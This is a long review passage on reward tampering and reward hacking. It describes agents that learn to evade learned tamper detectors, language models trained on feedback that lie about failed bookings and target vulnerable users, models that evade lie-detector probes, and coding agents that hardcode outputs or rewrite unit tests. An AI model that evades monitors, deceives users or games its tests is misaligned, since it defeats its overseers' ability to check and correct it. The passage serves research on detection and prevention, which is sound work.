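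Leaving out the reward is essential here. A popular alternative, the *bisimulation metric*, treats two states as close if they have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a common version of the formula:

d(s, s′) = |R(s) − R(s′)| + γ · (distance between the distributions of next states)

Here R is the expected reward under the current policy, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The second term can't be negative, so the distance is at least as large as the difference in rewards. If the designers calculated the distance from observed rewards, no pair of states could break the rule. The false 11 in Corners would move the corner further away from its neighbours.

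Distances based on travel time have a different problem, because travel between two states can take longer in one direction than in the other. Myers and colleagues give the example of climbing a mountain and sliding down it. Their distance allows for this asymmetry, but the distance rule needs one number for each pair of states. Suppose that the assistant can get its user hooked in a week, that recovery takes a year, and that a reward may change by 1 per week. With the shorter time, ratings may differ by only 1, so the rise from 3 to 9 is a conflict. With the longer time, they may differ by 52, so the rise goes unnoticed. The shorter time is better for catching this kind of tampering, but it also flags more honest changes.

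A learned distance could also introduce a loophole. A recorded trip from the kitchen to the shower shows only that the journey takes at most that many steps. If the robot always takes a long detour, a method trained on its trips may overestimate the distance, and the detector accepts larger jumps in reward over larger distances. Designers could reduce this risk by learning the distance before training on rewards, or from another agent's trips. Neither paper tests its distance on corrupt rewards, so how well the combination would work is unknown.

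Language models have no grid, but researchers can compare their internal representations of two pieces of text. *TDRM* (2025) uses this to measure how smoothly a reward model's scores change from one step of a solution to the next. It divides the change in score between neighbouring steps by a measure of the distance between their representations, and averages the results. A low average means a smooth reward model, which the paper treats as desirable. Smoothness may well make training more stable, but it isn't evidence that the scores are right. A reward model that learned to spread a falsely high score from one answer to similar ones would look smoother, as the second grid does.

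Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers instead of sudden changes in reward. They train a reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps mainly what matters for human preferences. They measure how far answers lie from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the original answers vary in each direction. They class an answer as a reward hack if fewer than 1% of normal answers would lie that far out. To discourage such answers during training, they add a penalty that grows with the distance.

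Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were consistently outliers. But the researchers used another language model, GPT-4, to identify which answers were hacked, so the result partly shows that two automatic methods agree. The penalty would also discourage answers that are unusual because they are better than anything the model produced before. A hack that starts close to ordinary answers, such as a slightly more flattering tone, would probably not differ enough from them to count as an outlier.

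## A learned detector that the trained agent bypassed

The distance rule of Mancuso and colleagues misses corruption that builds up gradually, and trusted states take people's time. A neural network might avoid both problems, because it can learn from examples to recognise tampering and then check every episode with almost no further effort. Uesato and colleagues trained such a network and used it to penalise an agent that could tamper with its own rewards. The agent learned to bypass the network, and this result is the most direct evidence they offer for their judgement about loopholes.

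### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab, the simulated world that Kumar and colleagues built for such tests, has no separate reward channel. Designers have to write any feedback into a *register*, a physical object inside the world. The usual register is a pair of blocks, the base and the offset block, and the reward is the distance between them along one axis. To send a reward of 1, the scoring process places the offset block 1 unit from the base's original position. The agent then reads the distance between the blocks' current positions.

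Pushing either block falsifies the reading, but only pushing the base causes a lasting error. Suppose the reward is 1. If the agent pushes the offset block 4 units further out, the reading becomes 5, but the scoring process puts the block back at the next step. If the agent instead pushes the base 20 units the other way, the reading becomes 21, and every later reading is also 20 too high because the scoring process still measures from the base's old position.

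In the *Unlock Door* task, the agent walks around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An agent with secure rewards earned 14.8 per episode on average. Pushing the base 20 units away adds more than 14.8 in a single step.

The researchers counted an episode as tampered if true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point, regardless of why the blocks moved. By this measure, even the agent with secure rewards, which gained nothing from the blocks, tampered in 6% of episodes, presumably because it sometimes bumped into them. The baseline for the other agents is therefore 6%, not zero.

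### A detector that looked nearly perfect

Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on labelled recordings of agents that had learned to tamper and agents that had trained on secure rewards. The detector estimated the probability of tampering, and the researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to that probability from the agent's reward. They also ended the episode whenever the probability passed 0.5, so that the agent couldn't outweigh the penalty by continuing to tamper.

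The first test used a tampering agent whose recordings the detector had not seen. The detector missed 0% of the episodes with tampering and fired in 98% of all episodes. Agents of this kind tampered in 78% of episodes on average, so some of these alarms may have been false, but the rate varied a lot between runs and the paper doesn't give it for this agent. The detector ended 0% of the episodes of the agent with secure rewards, so false alarms on honest behaviour were not a problem.

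In a second check, the researchers added the detector to the training of an agent with secure rewards, which already had no reason to touch the blocks. Tampering fell from 6% to 2%, and the return barely changed, from 14.8 to 14.4. This supports their claim that detection can actively discourage tampering.

The remaining 2% could have been a warning, though. If the detector ended none of these episodes, it missed some accidental tampering, which may look different from the tampering in the recordings. The improvement probably came from the penalty, which also applies when the estimated probability is below 0.5.

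### How the agent got past it

The researchers then trained an agent with the detector in place and the rewards stored in the blocks.

| Training setup | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in blocks, no detector | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards in blocks, with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Secure rewards, no detector | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure rewards, with detector | 2% | 14.4 |

The agent tampered in 84% of all episodes. The detector caught the tampering in 38% of all episodes and missed it in 46%. Its recall was therefore about 45% on the agent that trained against it, compared with 100% on the held-out agent.

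The ordinary agent had simply moved one block into position, while the new agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. The detector had learned from recordings of the first behaviour and apparently gave the second a low probability of being tampering. The new agent took longer to find this behaviour than the ordinary agent took to find tampering, so the detector did delay the problem. A designer who stopped training early enough might have concluded that the detector worked.

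At a recall of 45%, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of about 1.2 times the gain from undetected tampering. That gain was very large here, and the paper gives no figure for the penalty. The condition also assumes that catching the agent cancels its gain, but in this experiment the alarm only stopped further gains. An agent that gained 20 extra points per step for 50 steps before the alarm would keep those 1,000 points. Cancelling the whole episode's reward would have been a stronger deterrent, but it would have done nothing about the 46% of episodes in which the agent tampered unnoticed.

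The figures are averages over two runs, or *seeds*. Tampering rates for ordinary agents varied by 20 percentage points across three seeds, so the difference between 78% and 84% could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the detector made tampering worse. The gap between 84% and 6% is too large to explain by variation between seeds.

The experiment also tested only one detector, which the researchers trained beforehand. Saunders and colleagues reduced a similar problem with 20 minutes of relabelling, and Ibarz and colleagues avoided persistent reward hacking by collecting new feedback throughout training. A detector that kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour might have worked for longer, but somebody would have had to notice the new form of tampering and label it. A simulator makes that easy because it records both the true and the observed reward. Outside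 a simulator, labelling would require laborious checks.

It is unclear whether the result carries over to other tasks. Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a valid but incomplete test, meaning that failure is a serious warning but success proves little. They expected detection to be easier there than in most real applications, because REALab offers relatively few ways to tamper. But they had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents didn't discover tampering when it was too large. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens once an agent discovers tampering than of how often agents would discover it.

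### Removing the gain from tampering

Decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues' solution, builds on *approval feedback*, in which a supervisor scores each action on all its likely consequences. Optimisation is *myopic*, meaning that the agent learns to choose the highest-scoring action at each step and ignores later scores, because the supervisor has already taken the future into account.

In the experiment, the supervisor was a neural network taken from the agent with secure rewards, and it did not lower an action's score for tampering. An agent trained on its scores had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. But if collecting apples brought the agent next to a block, it picked up the block because this raised the score immediately.

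Decoupling is intended to remove this remaining incentive. If a is the action the agent takes and k is the independently drawn action it asks about, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here δ(s, k) is the true approval of k in state s, and c is the corruption caused by a. The paper assumes that c is the same whichever action the agent asks about. Since a and k are independent, the average contribution of c to the update is

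(average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. An adjustment that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely, and these changes cancel. The corruption therefore contributes nothing on average, however large it is.

One of the paper's examples has two actions: a good one with a true approval of 1, and a tampering one with a true approval of 0 that adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent receives a score of 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The table shows the scores under decoupled approval.

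| Action taken | Score if it asks about the good action | Score if it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Good action | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

In both rows, the good action scores 1 more than tampering. If the agent takes each action half the time, questions about the good action average 6 and questions about tampering average 5, so training favours the good action. Individual scores still change by 10 for reasons unrelated to the question, so learning is noisier than it would be with clean feedback.

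### How well decoupling worked

The researchers applied the idea to policy gradients and to *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is and usually chooses the one with the highest estimate.

| Unlock Door agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
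| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The policy gradient version matched the agent with secure rewards at 6%, compared with 78% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of that improvement came from approval and short-sighted optimisation, and decoupling removed much of what remained. In 1,000 small, randomly generated environments with large corruptions, the decoupled policy gradient agent always reached at least 80% of its supervisor's return, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them.

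The Q-learning version needs a correction, because its running estimates mix scores from different stages of training. Suppose the agent in the two-action example spends half of its training tampering 90% of the time and the other half tampering 10% of the time. It asks about tampering mostly during the first half, when the answers are inflated by 9 on average, and about the good action mostly during the second half, when they are inflated by 1. The answers about tampering then average 8.2 and those about the good action 2.8, although the comparison was fair at every step.

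To correct this, the algorithm gives more weight to questions it was unlikely to ask. Both halves then count equally for each action, and the averages return to 5 and 6. Without the correction, the Unlock Door agent tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. Decoupled approval therefore depends on the details of the learning algorithm as well as where the feedback comes from.

It also requires a lot of feedback. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, and an automatic supervisor gave them feedback at every step. At the 750 judgements an hour that Ibarz and colleagues reported for Atari clips, a person would need about 67 years of full-time work to give that much feedback. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes each judgement harder, because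 the person has to imagine the results of an action that the agent didn't take.

### When an action promotes itself

The corruption cancels only if it raises the scores for all questions equally. A *self-aggrandising* action breaks this assumption by specifically raising the score for questions about itself. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. In the personal assistant example, a user who is hooked on games rates the games more highly, but may not rate a well-run errand any higher than before.

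In the earlier example, users rate a day of good help 7 and a day of games 3, or 9 if they are hooked. Suppose first that the effect of the games wears off after one answer. If the assistant offers games with probability p, ratings for games average 3 + 6p, while ratings for help stay at 7. Training then favours help as long as p is below two thirds, so an assistant that rarely offers games at first would learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can tolerate some self-aggrandising actions if the agent is unlikely to choose them at each step, but they leave the proof to later work.

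But addiction usually lasts longer than one answer. Once the user is hooked, they give games a 9 and help a 7 whatever the assistant just did, so drawing the two actions independently no longer makes a difference. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of corruption. According to Kumar and colleagues, the two-block registers can permanently shift all feedback, but can't permanently raise the score for particular actions.

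### Combining decoupling with detection

Uesato and colleagues recommend combining decoupled approval with a detector, but their paper doesn't discuss a difficulty with this. Designers can't just subtract a penalty from the score whenever the detector fires, because the detector reacts to the action the agent took, while the update concerns the action it asked about. A penalty for the action taken is the same whichever action the agent asks about, so it cancels out, as the corruption does. In the two-action example, a penalty of 50 for tampering would change the scores in the bottom row from 11 and 10 to −39 and −40, so the good action would still lead by 1.

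The supervisor could include the penalty in its judgement of the action, but it would then have to predict that the action would tamper with the feedback. Otherwise, the penalty would have to reach the policy through a separate update on the action taken, using a channel that the agent can't corrupt.

An experiment in the appendix comes closest to the first option. In the Seek-Avoid task, where the agent must collect some objects and avoid others, the researchers trained the supervisor network with a penalty for tampering. They calculated the penalty by comparing true and observed rewards, so it had no loopholes. All the approval agents then tampered in 1–3% of episodes, compared with 68% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the supervisor ignored tampering, approval agents tampered often on this task.

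This is further evidence that good detection can discourage tampering. It doesn't test the recommended combination, though, because agents without decoupling did just as well as those with it. The missing experiment would pair a decoupled agent with a learned detector that has loopholes, such as the one that failed in Unlock Door.

### MONA and tampering that takes several steps

Later work from Google DeepMind developed the short-sighted part of the approach. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to maximise the reward for its current action plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. Later rewards don't affect the update for the current action, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a hack that will pay off in a later step.

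One test of MONA, Camera Dropbox, involves tampering with a sensor. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score with both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses data released with the original MONA paper and reports that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this hack in 91.5% of episodes, while one trained with MONA never did.

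In another test, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a detector penalises any mention of it. The model then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the finances of an English applicant more critically than the identical finances of a Welsh one. The detector's penalties stayed close to zero, as they did for the MONA agent, which didn't use nationality.

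The experiment shows that a monitor can miss a form of cheating that training rewards, but not that the monitor taught the model to hide the information. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality from the start.

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. Uesato and colleagues' approval agents without decoupling were also short-sighted, yet they tampered in 18% and 26% of Unlock Door episodes because they sometimes passed close enough to a block to benefit immediately from tampering. For the personal assistant, MONA would remove the reward for a two-month campaign to get the user hooked, but not for one flattering message just before a rating.

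Approval also has to reflect what the overseer expects, not what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried an alternative they consider conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model finished each loan decision, and they used its result as the approval score for the rewritten application. The cheating returned because the trained model learned to influence the frozen one through its tone.

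Training an agent this way also reduces its performance, since it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first. But they compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

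Heath tried something close to the missing combination of a detector and a method that removes incentives. In his version of MONA, approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking, both from simple learned classifiers. The best agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, and most of his results come from a single seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result is little evidence about whether the combination works.

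### Testing the finished agent

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector only to decide whether to deploy the finished system. A detector used this way doesn't have to catch every case of tampering, because one confirmed case is enough to reject the system.

The detector that failed in training would have passed this easier test. It still caught the evasive agent in 38% of episodes and stopped almost none of the honest agent's episodes. Over ten independent test episodes, the evasive agent would therefore have had less than a 1% chance of avoiding every alarm.

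That margin depends on when training stops. Uesato and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the detector catches tampering early in training but the agent eventually learns to evade it completely. The designers would see fewer alarms and might believe the agent had stopped tampering. The agent would then pass the deployment test too, because it would have learned during training to evade the same detector.

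*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defends using detectors as tests. It compares training against a detector to announcing a £1 million prize for the first person to say a certain phrase in French. A passer-by who speaks no French can look up a translation and win, so the test no longer identifies French speakers.

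A test that played no part in training is more informative, but how much it helps also depends on how common good systems are. If 10% of candidates are honest and honest ones are nine times as likely to pass, half of those that pass are honest. The essay considers a less favourable case, where 1% of systems are aligned with their designers' aims and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass. A system that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

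Designers must therefore decide which detectors to train against and which to save for testing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others for testing, and that how well designers can judge the result depends on the measures they leave out of training. Even a detector saved for testing loses value if designers use it repeatedly. If every candidate tampers but one in 100 passes the test, designers who keep retraining until one passes will deploy a system that tampers.

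## Screening preference data for language models with judges and lie detectors

Developers can train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers, or on thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. Both kinds of rating depend on what the rater knows, and the model can influence that through the text it writes. Suppose an assistant fails to book a flight but tells the user that the seat is reserved. The user gives a thumbs up, but would have given a thumbs down after seeing the error message. The observed feedback is positive even though the true feedback is negative, so training on it makes the lie more likely.

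Raters can't flag a lie they believe, so something else has to screen the data. Researchers have tried using a second language model to read each conversation, and a classifier applied to a model's internal state.

### A few vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training reinforced the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the lowest-rated sixteenth, to simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The conversations covered failed bookings, therapy, politics and advice about risky decisions.

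At first, the model behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds it was lying about bookings and encouraging users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal, because the simulated users rated such replies highly.

Most real users probably wouldn't reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers varied the share of therapy users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character. It gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, half of the users were vulnerable, and their notes differed from the others' only in their favourite colour. The model learned to use the colour to tell the two groups apart.

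This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests didn't reveal it either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming because they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user, but the distinction is blurry. Encouraging someone who already wants to gamble exploits a flaw in how that person rates replies. Hiding a failed booking is closer to what Everitt and colleagues described as tampering with the inputs to the reward, because the user bases the rating on false information.

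### Vetoes from a judge

To keep harmful conversations out of the training data, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, judge each one and veto those that it classed as harmful. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- an instruction that included a list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for any score above 2
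- the general instruction again, but with the vetoed conversations serving as examples of what not to do.

The first three discard the feedback and the fourth punishes the behaviour. The vetoes often reduced harm, but by less than the researchers had expected, and none of the four was clearly the best.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned to produce clearly harmful replies from the borderline conversations that passed. The deterrence condition doesn't account for this because it treats each form of tampering as a separate choice with its own recall. A language model generalises, so rewarding it for mildly encouraging a gambler can apparently also make strong encouragement more likely, even if the judge would veto every example of strong encouragement.

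The vetoes backfired in the booking conversations. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users will eventually discover a false reservation, but those who decide against the trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed. The judge often missed this behaviour, even though the researchers had shown it the error messages and told it that hiding an error counts as deception. Treating vetoed conversations as negative examples couldn't solve the problem, because this penalises only the behaviour the judge catches.

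The researchers also mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the models' scores on tests for flattery and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was getting better.

The general pattern in these 2024 experiments matters more today than their details. The users were simulated and the booking tool always failed. GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge by current standards, and a better one would probably recognise more of the subtle cases. But Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, so the problem wasn't limited to one small model.

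### Buying better labels where a lie detector fires

A lie that fools the rater may also fool a judge that reads only text. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*, which can indicate whether a statement is false even when the wording doesn't. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe to recognise lies and used it to decide which answers should get an expensive label.

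They assume two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if nothing alerts them to it, while expensive labellers know the facts and prefer the truth. The procedure has three steps:

1. Expensive labellers mark a small share of the answers as truthful or deceptive, and the probe learns from these labels.
2. The probe checks the remaining answers. Expensive labellers review the ones that it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
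3. The language model trains on the labellers' preferences.

The DolusChat dataset, built for this work, contains about 65,000 questions. Each comes with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The assistant reports this in the truthful answer, but in the deceptive one it denies any incident and mentions that usage is up by 12%.

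A fixed rule took the place of human labellers. It gave 2 points to a lie that the probe missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the probe caught. Cundy and Gleave then turned the points into comparisons with the same exponential formula that Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari clips. An undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula yields 12%.)

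The probe learned from 5% of the dataset in most experiments. It could catch most lies while flagging only about 0.1% of truthful answers, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. Those false alarms cost money but do no harm to honest behaviour here, because an expensive labeller clears them.

### Cheaper than random audits

The scoring rule gives an undetected lie 1 point more than the truth and a detected lie 2 points less, so G is 1 and P is 2 in the deterrence condition. Lying should therefore score lower on average than telling the truth once recall exceeds 1 / (1 + 2), or one third.

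Random audits by expensive labellers could meet this condition without a probe, but they would have to check more than a third of the answers, or over 40,000 out of 120,000. Cundy and Gleave consider a case in which 10% of the answers are lies and the developers train the probe on only 300 of those lies. Finding them takes about 3,000 expensive labels. A probe with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate then flags another 15,000 answers for the labellers to check. The total of 18,000 labels is less than half of what random audits would need, and the probe's recall is far above one third.

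The saving is smaller when lies are common. In the main experiments, half of the answers were lies. The probe therefore flagged so many answers that the procedure needed about 54,600 expensive labels and cost more than random audits would have.

Unlike a random audit's detection rate, the probe's 80% rate is an average over the lies in the dataset, and the language model may learn to tell different lies.

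### Why 57% recall was not enough

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two algorithms and compared the results. In GRPO, the language model writes eight answers to each question and learns from how a reward model scores them relative to each other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model learns directly from the stored pairs of answers and writes none of its own during training. They used GPT-4o to label which of the final answers were lies, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

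| Algorithm | Probe's recall during labelling | Share of final answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers. With GRPO, the share of lies rose abruptly to over 85% when recall fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall.

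In the second row, GRPO produced a model that lied, although under a simple reading of the deterrence condition it should have become honest. At 57% recall, a lie from the dataset earns 0.29 points on average, well below the 1 point for the truth. That recall is also above the deterrence threshold, which GRPO raises to about 50% when lies are rare because it rescales scores within a group. But the probe's recall on the lies this model told was close to zero, so each earned nearly the full 2 points. The condition still holds if d is the recall for the most profitable kind of lie.

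Uesato and colleagues saw the same failure in REALab. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their procedure doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the best policy is still to tell lies that the probe misses.

The honest results at high recall are therefore harder to explain than the dishonest ones. A probe with 95% recall also has loopholes, and an ideal learner would find them. GRPO probably didn't because the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. When the researchers trained the reward model on the exact points instead of noisy comparisons, it learned this better, and the probe needed a higher recall to keep the language model honest. With this stronger reward model, the share of lies was about 25% at 88% recall and about 90% at 70% recall. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy explains the whole increase in lying.

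DPO's advantage may also reflect a limit on what it can learn. It trains on two pre-written answers to each question, with no score for any other answer, so the model can't easily learn what the probe misses. That limit is useful here, but developers often prefer algorithms like GRPO because they tend to produce better models.

### Staying close to the starting point

Both algorithms include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which in these experiments was an honest one. In GRPO, the model maximises

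reward − β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to give it. If training has made an answer 22,000 times as likely, the logarithm is about 10. With β at 0.1, the usual value in these experiments, the penalty is then 1 point, which would cancel the whole gain from an undetected lie. With β at 0.001 it is only 0.01 points.

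The experiments broadly agree with this. At about 70% recall, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share fell towards zero as β increased. At about 90% recall, β made much less difference. β had no clear effect on DPO, where the share of lies stayed under 10% even with a very weak penalty.

In the deterrence condition, a KL penalty lowers G without any need to detect lies, but it penalises every change, including improvements. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the largest models could use a penalty this strong, since reasoning models are trained with ever smaller values of β. The penalty also works only if the reference model is honest.

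### How far the results carry over

Cundy and Gleave recommend a probe with recall above 90%, an algorithm that explores little, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. The monitor may be easier to provide than it sounds, because many lies from the dishonest GRPO model fell below the probe's alarm threshold but still scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold could have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

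Recall above 90% is realistic for DolusChat, where the probe was trained on the same kind of lies it had to catch. Real deception is more varied. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), most earlier probes learned to detect only a narrow class of deception, and models may represent different forms of deception differently. Comparisons between probes and monitors that read text have also had mixed results.

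It isn't clear whether larger models would make the problem better or worse. The chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random truthful answer rose from 98.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 99.5% for one with 70 billion, so detection gets easier. But larger models need fewer examples to learn, so a reward model might learn the probe's loopholes from the few lies that go undetected at high recall. The training experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters and showed no clear trend.

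Cundy and Gleave also tested a version that skips the expensive review and gives −1 to every answer the probe flags, which would save about 48,600 labels in the main experiments. It produced mostly honest models at 80–90% recall, but above 90% the share of lies appeared to rise again. To catch that many lies, the probe had to flag a substantial number of truthful answers, and without a review those answers also received −1. The labels therefore depended less on whether an answer was true and more on whether it triggered the probe. This part of the evidence is preliminary, and one model accounts for much of the rise.

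### Updating the probe during training

The probe in these experiments stayed fixed and read the original model's activations, even when it scored answers from the trained model. More recent work has tested whether a probe does better if it is updated as the model trains.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training against a fixed probe with training against one that is updated along the way. The researchers, at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, adjusted the language model to lower the probe's score, without using rewards or comparisons, and added a KL penalty to preserve the model's other abilities. In one set of experiments, the models initially complied with harmful requests. When the probe stayed fixed, its penalty fell to zero but the models kept complying, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated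 the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially.

After each step, the researchers updated the probe by running the current model on the same labelled answers as before and adjusting the probe to the new activations. This takes much less work than labelling new behaviour, which an adaptive detector in REALab would have required. It worked because the old labels were still correct, even though the model's internal representation of harm had shifted. An update might not help if training produced a kind of harm that the labelled answers didn't cover.

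In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, on examples in which models had been told to deceive. They then tested whether it would contradict its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of probes. These figures come from the best checkpoints on 100 test prompts, so they probably overstate the improvement somewhat. Still, the test differed from the training examples, which suggests that the model learned more than how to pass one probe.

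The models that learned to avoid harm almost never refused a request openly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced garbled text. A probe can push a model away from harmful answers without indicating what a good answer would be. The honesty training didn't cause this odd behavior.

Some people think developers shouldn't train on such signals at all. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called doing so "the most forbidden technique", because a model might learn to evade the tools its developers need to audit it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives evidence against a total ban. After training, new probes could still distinguish honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly, and harmful from harmless ones about as well as in the original models. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based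 Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, got similar results when they trained against probes for toxic language. Fitting new probes afterwards restored high accuracy, and using many different probes during training added little benefit.

A fixed probe doesn't always fail. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B-IT for retracting or correcting its false claims. Like Cundy and Gleave, they ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, but the model being trained learned the intended behaviour. The probes cost about $3,800 to run for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language model with web search.

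The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Changes in what the model wrote unprompted accounted for only 10 percentage points of this reduction. The other 48 depended on probes that continued to flag doubtful claims after training and prompted the model to reconsider them. Prasad and colleagues believe correcting claims was easier to learn than evading the probes, but accept that longer training might change this.

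Freezing the copy can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave also froze it and got a model that lied. What else the training rewarded may matter more. Prasad and colleagues didn't reward false claims in themselves, so the model could gain from one only if the probes made a mistake. The probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments didn't have to outweigh a reward for harm or dishonesty either. Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, which is closer to what happens when a rater believes the lie. None of these studies tested an updated probe against such a reward.

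## Penalising or discarding detected reward hacks in coding tasks

Checking whether an assistant has lied usually takes someone who knows the facts, but anyone can test a program by running it. Researchers who train models on programming tasks can therefore measure exactly how often a detector is wrong, and compare penalising flagged answers with discarding them. Penalties mostly did better, as the deterrence calculation suggests, but they worked reliably only when the researchers had shown the detector the hack in advance.

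### Passing tests without solving the problem

In a typical task, the model writes a program to solve a problem, such as finding the median of two sorted lists. The training system then runs unit tests, each of which compares the program's output for a given input with the known correct output. For example, one test might check that the program returns 2 for the lists [1, 3] and [2]. The system rewards the model if every test passes.

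*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from UC San Diego, describes two ways a model can pass tests without solving the problem. It can hardcode outputs, for instance by writing a program that returns 2 whenever it receives [1, 3] and [2]. This is reward gaming, because the tests run as written but cover too few cases to catch it. The model can also rewrite the tests to remove the ones it fails, which is tampering because it interferes with the process that computes its score.

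Some hacks are harder to classify as tampering or gaming. A program can redefine "equals" so that every comparison returns true. This is tampering, even though the text of the tests stays the same, because the result no longer depends on the answer. Copying the expected answers from a hidden file is closer to gaming because the scorer still works as designed, even though the model may have to get around access restrictions to reach the file.

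Denison and colleagues had already reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) that language models could go from simple hacks such as flattery to editing the code that computed their own reward.

### A test function that the model could replace

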